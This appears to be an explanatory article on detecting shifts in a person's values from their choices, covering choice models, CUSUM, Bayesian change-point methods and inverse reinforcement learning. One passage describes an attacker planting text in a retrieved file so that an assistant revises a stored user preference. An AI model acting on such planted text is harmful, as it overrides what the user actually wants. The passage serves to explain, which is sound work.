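# Detecting a Change in a Person's Values by Comparing New Choices with a Model of Past Ones

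## Comparing a person's new choices with a model of their old ones

Detecting a change in a person's values from their choices is a problem in statistics, economics, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) research. The basic procedure is to estimate a statistical model from the person's past choices and use it to predict each new one. A monitor compares the predictions with what the person actually does and flags a divergence when the two stop agreeing. A divergence may come from a value shift, meaning a lasting change in what matters to the person, but it may also come from half a dozen other causes, and most of the difficulty is in telling them apart.

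Suppose a donor gives regularly, each time choosing between a local cause and a distant one where money does more good. Over a long history, the donor picked the distant cause 90% of the time. In the last ten gifts, they picked the local cause four times, when the old pattern would predict about one. The donor may have come to care more about people nearby, or there may be a more ordinary explanation.

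### Preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as the donor preferring the distant cause to the local one. A value is the weight the donor gives to a consideration, such as doing the most good or standing by neighbours, across many choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it orders two options without explaining why one comes first, and argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. The distinction matters for a monitor because a preference can reverse while every value stays the same. If the distant charity closes its best programme, the donor may switch to the local cause for the same reason they once chose the distant one.

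Much AI research doesn't separate values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is less reliable because their annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic.

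### The choice model

To keep values apart from preferences, a model needs one set of numbers for the options and another for the person. The standard choice model has both. It gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b w·(xA − xB)))

The symbols xA and xB are lists of the measurable properties, or features, of options A and B. The list w gives each feature a weight, and these weights represent the person's values. The dot means that each feature difference is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up, which gives A's weighted advantage over B. The number b sets how consistently the person follows the weights. At b = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as b grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the one with the higher weighted score.

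Suppose the donor's model has two features, good done per pound and closeness to home. The distant cause scores 3 and 0 on these, and the local cause scores 1 and 1, so the differences are 2 and −1. With weights of 0.8 on good done and 0.6 on closeness, the distant cause has a weighted advantage of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If b is 2.2, the probability that the donor gives to the distant cause is 1/(1 + exp(−2.2 × 1.0)), or 90%.

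*Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (2021) traces the formula to the psychologist Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment", to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, and to McFadden, who gave it an economic basis. In McFadden's account, people always choose the option with the highest utility, but part of that utility is random. The formula follows under certain assumptions about the random part.

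Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The model assigns a probability to each option the person chose. If the choices are assumed to be independent, the probability of the whole history is the product of these probabilities, as *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) sets out. If the donor had met the same pair of causes 100 times and chosen the distant one 90 times, the product would be p^90 × (1 − p)^10, where p is the probability that the donor chooses the distant cause. This product is largest when p = 0.9.

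That single pair could not determine the weights, though. A donor who cared nothing for closeness, with weights of 1 and 0 and b at 1.1, would also give to the distant cause 90% of the time. Only pairs with different gaps between the options can distinguish the two donors. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues therefore showed each participant 60 pairs of kidney patients per session and asked who should get the one available kidney (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). Most of the pairs had randomly chosen features, such as years of life gained and number of dependants. The researchers estimated each participant's weights from the answers, then rescaled them so that their squares sum to 1, as the donor's do. Some convention like this is necessary because doubling every weight and halving b leaves the predictions unchanged.

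Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe the usual routine as a loop of presenting a pair of options, recording the answer, and refitting the model to all the answers so far. A monitor has to stop refitting the model at some point, because otherwise the new choices become part of the model they are supposed to be compared with.

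Once fitted, the model gives a probability for pairs the donor has never seen, which can't be calculated from the record of 90% distant gifts alone. Suppose the distant cause now does only 2 units of good per pound, against 1 for the local cause. The weighted advantage drops to 0.2, and the probability of a distant gift drops to 61%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have two reservations about treating values as weights on features. First, the model assumes that a person can always trade one value off against another, but people sometimes face options so different in kind that neither seems better. A donor who finds neighbours and strangers incomparable may choose neighbours one time and strangers the next, and the model will record this as inconsistency. Second, some values are hard to assess from the option alone. To judge whether an act is *helpful*, for example, one must first work out what the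 other person was trying to do.

### Rival explanations of the four local gifts

The most mundane explanation is response noise, variation in a person's answers when their values have not changed. A fitted probability of 90% already allows for one local gift in ten, so a run of four will occasionally occur. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who puts equity before efficiency in sharing out medical resources one day and says the opposite the next, although nothing relevant has changed. In their experiment, people contradicted themselves more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients nearly the same score. The formula predicts this, because the probability approaches one half as the weighted advantage shrinks. Keswani and colleagues also consider "preference noise", in which the weights themselves vary from one occasion to the next. A donor who feels neighbourly on some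 mornings and not on others has preference noise, but their values have not shifted as long as the average stays the same.

In a context switch, a person chooses differently because the setting has changed, while their values stay the same. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give the example of a user who wants brevity in short team meetings and depth in design reviews. Similarly, the donor may have made the four local gifts at neighbourhood events, with neighbours watching, and still give to the distant cause from home. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) instructs a language model not to count a conditional statement such as "I like X when tired" as a changed preference. The pair of options being compared can also act as a context. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), the features that count depend on the pair, so a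 person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A even though a single ranking underlies the choices.

New information changes what the donor believes about the options. Perhaps they have read an evaluation and now believe that the distant programme does less than advertised. They give each feature the same weight as before, but their scores for the options' features no longer match those in the monitor's data.

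Sometimes the options have changed. If the distant cause's advantage has narrowed as in the calculation above, the fitted model gives a 39% chance of a local gift each time. That is about four local gifts in ten, which matches the donor's record without any change in the donor's values. A smaller budget can have the same effect. A local food bank may make excellent use of twenty pounds but have little use for five hundred, so the gap between the causes is smaller for a donor who now gives less.

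The errors may also come from a badly fitted model. Keswani and colleagues simulate people who decide by a short series of yes-or-no rules, while the fitting procedure assumes weighted sums, and people who consider features that the procedure leaves out. In either case, even the best weighted sum keeps making errors. For example, the donor's rule might be "give to the distant cause, unless there is an emergency at home". If the town flooded last month but never during the recorded history, the four local gifts follow from a rule the donor has had all along.

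The choices may also not be the donor's, because a partner may have used the same account. With AI assistants, other people's text can get in through the documents and web pages the assistant reads. Hossain and colleagues describe an assistant that has recorded a user's liking for detailed technical explanations and then, in week six, encounters a sentence asking for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity in one setting only, or may be speaking sarcastically after a long answer. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a retrieved file. The assistant cannot distinguish these cases from that exchange alone.

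The remaining possibility is that the donor's values, w, have changed. If the weights went from 0.8 and 0.6 to about 0.52 and 0.85, the probability of a distant gift on the old menu would fall to 60%. But it would also fall to 60% if the weights stayed the same and b fell from 2.2 to 0.4, which would mean only that the donor had stopped paying attention.

Machine learning has terms for the different ways a person's values can change. They describe types of "concept drift", a change in the process that generates the data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an overview of the field, gives the example of a woman reading the news. She becomes interested in New Zealand meat prices suddenly, when she is assigned to write about them, and in property gradually, as she thinks about buying a flat. According to the overview, the first signs of a gradual change are easy to mistake for random noise.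 *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) keeps the sudden, gradual and recurrent types and treats incremental drift as a separate type, which passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary between old and new.

The donor might change abruptly after moving house, gradually over a year as more and more gifts follow the new weights, or every winter and back again in spring. The winter pattern is close to a context switch, because a model that includes the season as a feature can predict it without any change in the weights. Hossain and colleagues count context-switching as a form of genuine drift, but it is not one if a value is defined as a weight that holds across many choices. Keswani and colleagues describe another borderline case, in which a person drops some considerations after a few comparisons to save effort. The weights that govern their choices have changed, but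 one would hesitate to say that their values have.

How long a monitor should wait for a new pattern to settle also depends partly on how the person's values shift. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for updating preference models, includes a simulation in which preferences change during the first three of ten rounds and then stay fixed. The paper describes endless drift as unrealistic, but this is an assumption of the simulation, not a measurement of people.

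### Why stored preferences need watching

*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) dates computer models of individual users to the late 1970s. An early system, Grundy, acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Any such model can go out of date. *SIFT* (2026), a study of search logs at the lodging company Airbnb, found that some guests kept filtering by capacity but wanted larger places in later years, a change that a fixed summary of past behaviour misses. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of AI assistants over long series of tasks, includes a user who likes pork at first but later has a rule against it, so an assistant relying on the old preference would order the wrong dinner.

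The opposite error is to overreact. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained records of users' engagement with particular categories of content. In 77% of them the user kept returning to the category, and in 13% the interest faded. These are interests, not values, so the percentages do not apply to the donor, but they suggest why a monitor should not treat every lapse as a change in values. The paper also describes how a system can dismiss a small recent signal as noise when it marks the start of a new preference. An assistant that manages the donor's giving could keep sending nine gifts in ten abroad for years after the donor's values had changed, or it could redirect the money after one unusual month.

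### Detecting, explaining and deciding

A monitor's flag shows only that the new choices fit the old model badly. Finding out why and deciding what to do or say about it are separate tasks. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review with the same title as the 2010 overview, likewise divides its field into drift detection, understanding and adaptation.

The fitted model and the new choices are enough to detect a change, but explaining it usually requires other information, such as where the donor made each gift, who was logged in, and what the donor had read. Further gifts also help, because the possible explanations imply different future giving.

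| Explanation | What to expect of the donor's later gifts |
|---|---|
| Response noise | A return to about one local gift in ten |
| Context switch | Local gifts at neighbourhood events, distant gifts from home |
| New information | Local gifts until the donor's opinion of the distant programme recovers |
| Changed menu or budget | A distant share that rises and falls with the gap in good done per pound |
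| Badly fitted model | Wrong predictions that cluster around something left out, such as local emergencies |
| Someone else's input | No surplus of local gifts once the partner has a separate account |
| Value shift | Local gifts in every setting and on the old menu, with closeness counting for more in other decisions too, such as where to volunteer |

Some systems detect a change from what the person says about it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* instructs the language model to look for phrases such as "changed my mind about". This works when people announce their changes, but the donor has given money without announcing any change.

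Even with an explanation for the new choices, an adviser still has to decide how to respond. Hossain and colleagues give their assistant six possible responses to a contradicting statement: keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, revise it, hold the new claim back until something confirms it, or ask the user. If the local gifts all came from neighbourhood events, narrowing is the natural choice. If a partner made them, the old belief should stand. Even an adviser who was certain that the donor's weights had changed would have to decide whether to follow the new weights at once or ask the donor first, though asking might influence the answer.

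## Detecting a change in a stream of choices

A monitor needs a rule for how many surprising choices should raise a flag. It can start by calculating how likely the donor's last ten gifts would be if the donor's values had not changed. If the donor still gives to the distant cause 90% of the time, and each gift is independent of the others, the chance of four or more local gifts in ten is about 1.3%. This figure assumes that the donor's values are the same as before, so it is not the chance that they are, though it is easily misread that way. Finding the chance of a change also requires knowing how likely the gifts would be if the donor's values had changed, and how common such changes are.

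### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed choices if the person has changed, divided by their probability if nothing has changed. Suppose the donor's rate of distant gifts has fallen from 90% to 60%. Each local gift then multiplies the ratio by 4, because its probability has risen from 10% to 40%, and each distant gift multiplies it by two thirds. Four local and six distant gifts give a ratio of 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, which is about 22.

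The probability that the donor has changed depends on both this ratio and the prior probability, which is how likely a shift seemed before the ten gifts. If the prior is 1%, the odds of a shift start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 22 to 99, which is a probability of about 19%. Another local gift straight afterwards would raise it to 48%, and a second to 78%. The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how often people's values change.

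False alarms become more likely when an assistant tracks many values at once. Suppose it tracks 20 values, checks ten new choices for each, and flags a value when four or more of the ten go against a pattern the person has followed 90% of the time. Even if the person never changes, each value has a 1.3% chance of being flagged in each round of checks. Across 20 values, that averages about 0.26 false alarms per round, or roughly one every four rounds.

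Monitors usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because this turns the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, each local gift adds 1.39 to the total and each distant gift subtracts 0.41. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*, a survey of the field, that the average step is negative before a change and positive after it. For the donor, the average step is −0.23 at the old rate and +0.31 at the new one.

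When the options vary, the fitted model gives a different probability for each choice. For example, the donor's new weights might be 0.52 on good done and 0.85 on closeness. If the distant cause now does only 2 units of good per pound, the old weights give a 39% chance of a local gift and the new ones 67%, so a local gift multiplies the ratio by only 1.7. If the old and new weights gave the same probability for some pair of causes, the donor's choice between them would not be evidence for or against a change.

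### The CUSUM rule

The calculation so far treats the last ten gifts as a block, but in monitoring, the right place to start counting isn't known in advance. If we added up the logarithms from the first gift on record, the old evidence would outweigh the new. A hundred gifts at the old rate would bring the total down to about −23, and the donor would then have to make about 73 gifts at the new rate to bring it back to zero.

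The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, for inspecting factory output. His cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, never lets the total fall below zero:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + log-likelihood ratio of the latest choice)

The monitor raises a flag when W reaches a threshold h. The table shows the rule applied to the donor's ten gifts, in one possible order.

| Gift | Cause | Step | W after the gift |
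|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant | −0.41 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Local | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Distant | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | Distant | −0.41 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Local | +1.39 | 1.96 |
| 6 | Distant | −0.41 | 1.56 |
| 7 | Local | +1.39 | 2.94 |
| 8 | Local | +1.39 | 4.33 |
| 9 | Distant | −0.41 | 3.92 |
| 10 | Distant | −0.41 | 3.52 |

With a threshold of 6.9, the monitor does not flag a change, though three more local gifts in a row would trigger it. Reaching the threshold from zero takes at least five local gifts.

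The reset also has a statistical justification, because it makes W equal the largest log-likelihood ratio across all possible change points. In the table, the best candidate is just before the second gift, because the first gift fits the old rate better than the new one. CUSUM therefore estimates when the change began and measures the evidence for it in a single pass.

Page was improving on Walter Shewhart's control charts, which compare each new measurement with fixed limits and ignore the earlier ones. Such a chart would be useless for the donor, since it would have to flag every local gift or none. CUSUM works on yes-or-no data because it adds up evidence from successive observations. *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* (2018) describes how to use it in the same way on recordings of nerve cells, where each data point is whether a cell fired in a short interval.

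### False alarms and detection delay

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay. Theorists usually measure false alarms by the average number of observations before one occurs when nothing has changed. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a guarantee for a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points. If the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches 1,000, it will make at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm. CUSUM uses only the largest of those ratios, which cannot exceed their sum, so the same minimum applies to CUSUM with h = ln 1000, or about 6.9. For the donor, the true average is well above this minimum, at several thousand gifts.

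*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this theory to the text that language models produce, has a simple way to understand the delay. Each observation after a change supplies a certain amount of evidence on average. Allowing one false alarm in every γ observations means waiting for ln γ units of evidence, so the delay is about ln γ divided by the evidence per observation. For a choice between two options, the average evidence is

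D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the old probability of a local gift and q is the new one. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. If the donor's rate of distant gifts falls from 90% to 60%, D is 0.31. If it falls only to 80%, D is 0.044.

| Threshold h | Average gifts before a false alarm, at least | Delay for a fall to 60% | Delay for a fall to 80% |
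|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 = 4.6 | 100 | 15 gifts | 104 gifts |
| ln 1000 = 6.9 | 1,000 | 22 gifts | 156 gifts |
| ln 10000 = 9.2 | 10,000 | 30 gifts | 207 gifts |

When the change is large, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only seven or eight gifts. Small changes are the main difficulty, because a fall one third the size takes seven times as long to detect. If the donor gives once a month, the detection times in the middle row are almost two years for the larger fall and 13 years for the smaller one. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a similar example, in which the average of a stream of random measurements rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the first 500. The change is invisible in a plot of the data, and their detector takes about 500 more measurements to find it.

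Another rule could not shorten these delays by much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule can have the shortest average delay for every possible change point. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case, and he showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard for any permitted rate of false alarms. CUSUM's worst case is a change that comes when W is zero. If chance local gifts have already raised W, the flag comes sooner.

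The delays in the table are first-order approximations, which leave out how far the total overshoots the threshold and what its value was when the change happened. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared theory with simulation for a related rule that uses a prior, on measurements whose average rises by one standard deviation. When the probability of a false alarm was 0.56%, the average delay in the simulation was 13.9 observations, while the first-order formula gives 10.2. When false alarms were a thousand times rarer, the average delay was 27.6 and the formula gives 23.7. The formula underestimated the delay by about four observations both times, which matters less as the delay grows. Individual delays also vary widely. The donor's monitor, with an average delay of 22 gifts, might raise its flag after five gifts or after more than forty.

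The optimality results also assume that the old and new rates are known and that observations are independent. The donor's gifts may not be independent. If local appeals cluster every December, local gifts will too, and several in a row will be more common than they would be under independence. This will make the true rate of false alarms higher than the stated one.

The right threshold also depends on how quickly choices accumulate and how many values the monitor watches. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* counts false alarms per word-like unit of text, and notes that a rate per document would differ by a factor of the document's length. One false alarm per 1,000 choices means one every 83 years for a monthly donor, but one every 20 days for a person whose assistant records 50 choices a day. If the monitor watched 20 values, with one choice for each value per round, it would need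 h = ln 20000, or 9.9, to keep the guarantee of 1,000 rounds between false alarms. The delay in detecting a fall to 60% would then be about 32 gifts.

### When the new rate is unknown

So far the monitor has been tuned to detect a fall to 60%. If the donor's rate falls to 80% instead, local gifts still add 1.39 and distant gifts subtract 0.41, but only one gift in five is local. The average step is −0.05, so W keeps falling back to zero and the monitor raises a flag only by chance. The same happens for any new rate above about 77%. The 156-gift delay in the table applies only to a monitor tuned to detect a fall to 80%.

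The generalised likelihood ratio rule does not require the new rate to be specified in advance. For every possible change point, it finds the new rate that best fits the later choices and uses that rate to calculate the ratio. The monitor raises a flag if the largest ratio reaches the threshold. With a full choice model, the monitor similarly refits the weights to the choices after each possible change point and compares the fit of the new weights with that of the old ones.

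This flexibility makes false alarms more common. If the last three gifts were all local, the best-fitting new rate is 100% local, and the three gifts are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times more probable at that rate than at the old one. Three local gifts in a row would therefore reach the threshold of ln 1000, while the monitor set to detect 60% needs five. An unchanged donor would make three in a row about once every 1,100 gifts, and other patterns would also trigger the rule. A monitor that uses this rule needs a higher threshold or a limit on which changes count, such as ignoring any shift smaller than ten percentage points.

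The problem also affects the ratio of 22 for the donor's ten gifts. That ratio uses a new rate of 60%, which fits the gifts best, so any other rate would give a lower ratio. Someone who had no idea beforehand what the new rate would be could average over all rates from 0% to 100%, weighting them equally. The ratio then falls to 8.1, and with a prior of 1%, the probability of a shift falls from 19% to about 8%.

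### When the old rate is uncertain

The old rate is also an estimate. If the donor gave to the distant cause in 18 of 20 past gifts, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be 80%. If we allow for this uncertainty and treat every rate as equally plausible before the first gift, the chance of four or more local gifts in the next ten rises from 1.3% to 6.7%. With a longer history of 90 distant gifts in 100, the chance is 2.2%.

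The evidence for a shift weakens accordingly. The table starts from a prior of 1% and uses the same ten gifts throughout.

| What the monitor takes as known | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate of 90% and new rate of 60% | 22 | 19% |
| Old rate of 90% only | 8.1 | 8% |
| Neither rate, with 100 past gifts | 5.0 | 5% |
| Neither rate, with 20 past gifts | 2.0 | 2% |

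In the last case, four local gifts in ten should count as only weak evidence that the donor has changed, because the monitor cannot easily distinguish a donor who has changed from one who was never as committed to the distant cause as the first 20 gifts suggested. Keeping the fitted model fixed does not make its estimates more certain.

### Bayesian change-point detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method that can handle both unknown rates at once. It estimates the "run length", the number of observations since the last change point. The true run length is unknown, so the monitor keeps a probability for every possible value and updates them all after each choice.

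Suppose the donor has made 100 gifts. The current run might cover all 100, the last ten, or only the last one. For each run length, the monitor estimates the donor's rate from the gifts in that run and calculates the probability of the next gift. If a run contains 100 gifts and ten were local, the probability that the next gift is local is about 11%. A run that has just begun contains no gifts, so the monitor uses its starting assumption, which might be 50%.

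When the gift arrives, the monitor multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that run length assigned to the gift. It then moves a small share of the total, called the hazard rate, to a run length of zero in case a change has just happened, and increases every other run length by one. If change points come once in 100 gifts on average, and are equally likely at any time, the hazard rate is 1%. Finally, the monitor rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. After several local gifts, the short runs become more probable and the long one less probable.

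The result is a probability for every possible change point. A monitor could raise a flag when the probability of a change within the last 20 gifts passes one half. An assistant could also predict the next choice without raising a flag, by averaging the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. If there were a 30% chance that the donor had recently changed, predictions based on the new pattern would get 30% of the weight.

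Adams and MacKay ran the method on three real data sets, none of them about preferences. The first was 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, where the estimated change points corresponded well with visible jumps between layers of rock. The second was daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the third was the dates of fatal coal-mining explosions between 1851 and 1962. For the last two, they plotted the results beside historical events such as the 1973 oil embargo and the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887. These examples demonstrate the method but don't measure its accuracy, because nobody knows the true change points and the paper reports no rate of false alarms.

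Two of the method's assumptions matter when it is applied to a person's choices. The method needs a hazard rate, and if the rate is too high, the monitor treats every cluster of odd choices as a new run. Adams and MacKay set theirs by hand, at one change per 250 observations for the well and stock index data and one per 1,000 weeks for the mine data. They also assume that the new state is unrelated to the old one. If a donor favoured local causes every winter, the method would have to learn this afresh each year, because it doesn't use what it learned in earlier winters.

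*Detecting and adapting to change in user preference* (2005), presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes an earlier system for handling changing preferences in uses such as medical decisions. The system asked people to choose between gambles, estimated their attitude to risk, and then used two indicators of change. One was based on conflicts between new choices and the current model. The other was based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, whatever its distribution. When an indicator passed a preset threshold, the system learned the person's preferences again. It performed significantly better with this adaptation than without it, but the test used real patients' preferences with a simulated change. The test therefore shows that the system could respond to a change the researchers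 had introduced, but not how often it would mistake ordinary wavering for a change.

### Letting the weights move

Change-point methods divide a history into stretches with constant weights. If the donor shifts towards local causes a little each month, there is no single change point to find. The alternative is to let the model's weights change over time.

The simplest method is a sliding window, where the monitor refits the model to only the most recent choices. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect a change. With a window of ten gifts, the estimate of a 90% rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it fluctuates even if nothing changes. With 100 gifts, the standard error is 3 points, but 50 gifts after a sudden change, half the window still comes from before it.

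A gentler version moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new choice. An ordinary average gives the thousandth gift only a thousandth of the weight, so it barely moves by then, whereas an estimate with a fixed step of 5% keeps responding. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, analyse how well a fixed-step estimator can follow a goal that occasionally jumps. They consider goals that jump more slowly than the estimator adjusts, at the same pace, and faster. The equal-pace case is the hardest to analyse, because the estimate never settles into a smooth path and its long-run behaviour keeps switching at random. In their proofs and simulations, the observer watches learning algorithms and gets noisy measurements of the direction each one follows to improve, which reveal much more than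 a donor's gifts would.

Other models include the drift explicitly, with each weight equal to its previous value plus a small random step. The fitting procedure finds the path of weights that best balances smoothness against agreement with the choices. The typical step size plays the same role as the length of the window. If the model allows only tiny steps, it will spread a sudden shift over many choices, and if it allows large ones, response noise will look like changes in the weights.

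DeSarbo, Fong and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Preference/Utility Functions*, built a Bayesian model of this general kind for people who answer a long series of questions. They applied it to students' preferences for apartments with different features, and in simulations it recovered several kinds of change that they had built into the data. They list learning, additional information, fatigue and limited memory as causes of change, all of which can occur without a change in values. For example, a tired student who starts looking only at the rent would also show a rising weight on rent.

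### Goals inferred from sequences of actions

All of these methods treat each choice as complete in itself, but an action often matters mainly for what it leads to, as when the donor sits through a dull committee meeting to get a local shelter built. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from sequences of actions. It estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, such that the observed actions would be sensible steps towards future reward. In most versions, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected total reward, just as the probability of a gift depends on the weighted score in the donor's model.

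The usual versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the reward function never changes. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) drop this assumption in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. They model the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location. The maps stay fixed while their weights drift smoothly as a random walk. The method alternates between estimating the maps and estimating the weights until both settle.

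The researchers first recovered known maps and weights from simulated journeys on a 5-by-5 grid. They then applied the method to recordings of two groups of ten mice, which had explored a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at a single place in the maze, and the other was not thirsty. From 200 journeys by the thirsty mice, the method found one map with reward at the water and another with reward on the way home. The weight on water started high and then fell, and after about six seconds home was the more rewarding place. For the other group, the method found a home map and an "explore" map with reward for venturing into the maze. For both groups, the model predicted held-out journeys much better than models with a fixed reward did.

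This is good evidence that the animals' goals changed, but not that their values did. A thirsty mouse that drinks and goes home has satisfied a need, and it will want water again later. In the terms used for the donor, this is closer to a context switch than a value shift. The method also depends on repetition. Ashwood and colleagues say that it needs more than a hundred journeys, and they used clustering to select journeys with a similar time course, which also excluded roughly the first 25 from each animal. A person whose values change once over several years provides the equivalent of only one journey.

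As with the donor, the overall size of the weights can't be separated from how consistently the mouse follows them. If a mouse simply became careless, all of its weights would shrink together, so only a change in their proportions would suggest different goals.

Other researchers assume that an animal switches between a few distinct goals instead of changing smoothly. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the chance of switching depends only on the current goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) lets both the switching and the rewards depend on other factors, including recent history, since an animal that has just drunk has less reason to look for water.

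*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), or PRISM, replaces the fixed stretch of history with a small neural network that learns which information from past steps to keep. The network estimates which of several goals is active at each step, and the method estimates a separate reward function for each goal. The first test used a simulated traveller with a hidden frustration level, which rises each time it hits a barrier and makes it more likely to give up. PRISM's estimates tracked this level, and it predicted new journeys better than the four methods it was compared with, including the one in which switching depends only on the current goal.

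Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to data from the thirsty mice, divided into 238 sequences of 500 steps. It found goals that they labelled water, home and explore. On sequences not used in training, PRISM predicted better than the 2025 method with a fixed stretch of history, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 (closer to zero is better). They also applied it to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. It separated approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and standing idle without being given these phases in advance.

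They think their results suggest that both animals and artificial agents switch between discrete goals. But the maze data don't settle this, because the comparison on those data did not include Ashwood and colleagues' model of smooth drift. PRISM also assumes a small set of goals from the start, so it cannot easily represent a value that the person has never acted on. It would suit a donor who alternates between a winter pattern and a summer one. Because it works on complete recordings, it explains past switches but does not flag new ones as they happen.

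Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the more basic problem that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Someone who moves from A to B, for example, may like B or dislike A. Even more explanations are possible if the reward can change at every step, so Shehab and colleagues choose the one with the fewest switches between reward functions. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch of time for as long as a single reward function can explain everything in it. When none can, it marks a switch and starts a new stretch. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of switches.

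The test was a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, with five switches in 50 time steps and ten randomly generated sets of rewards. When the algorithm had the exact probabilities of every action, it found all five switches. When it had to estimate those probabilities from recorded journeys, it needed an enormous number of journeys.

| Recorded journeys | Average switches found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
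| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

The algorithm never reported more switches than there were. With less data, more of the behaviour is compatible with an unchanged reward, so the algorithm misses changes rather than reporting false ones. That is the better error for a monitor that must not report a change to people without good reason, though it may not be for other uses. The algorithm needs so much data partly because it estimates the probability of each action separately for every location and time step. The donor's model, with two weights for all gifts, needs far less data, but only because it assumes much more about how the donor chooses.

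*An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) studies human decisions. It mentions investors who take fewer risks as they age, then examines how doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its method divides each patient's record into stages, groups similar stages, and learns a separate pattern of treatment for each group. The method allows for irregular gaps between measurements, which can range from seconds to days, and it significantly outperformed five other methods on the sepsis data.

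Yang and colleagues describe the doctors' reward functions as evolving, but a doctor who treats severe shock differently from a mild infection may want the patient to live in both cases. The stages follow the patient's condition, so a model that included the condition as a feature might need only one set of weights, just as adding the season would account for the donor's winter gifts. In economists' revealed-preference tests, which look for a change point without estimating any weights, a change in circumstances can also look like a change in values.

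## What choices can prove about changed preferences, and what they cannot

If a monitor assumes the wrong formula for how a person chooses, the formula's errors may look like a change in the person. Economists avoid this problem with tests that assume almost no formula. These tests check whether any stable ranking of the options, in which more is better, could explain every choice on record. If none could, the person's preferences changed, the person made mistakes, or the record leaves something out.

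### Contradictory purchases

The tests rely on revealed preference, the idea that people who buy one bundle of goods when they could have bought another show that they prefer the first. Suppose the donor buys meals for a local shelter and mosquito nets for a distant clinic. From the first year to the second, the price of a meal doubles and the price of a net halves.

| Year | Price of a meal | Price of a net | Donor buys | Cost | Cost of the other year's bundle |
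|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 meals, 4 nets | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 meals, 2 nets | £10 | £8 |

In the first year, the donor bought 2 meals and 4 nets. They could have bought 4 meals and 2 nets for £8 and spent the other £2 on something extra, so they must have preferred what they bought. In the second year, they bought 4 meals and 2 nets, even though 2 meals and 4 nets would have cost £2 less. This reveals the opposite preference, so no single ranking explains both purchases.

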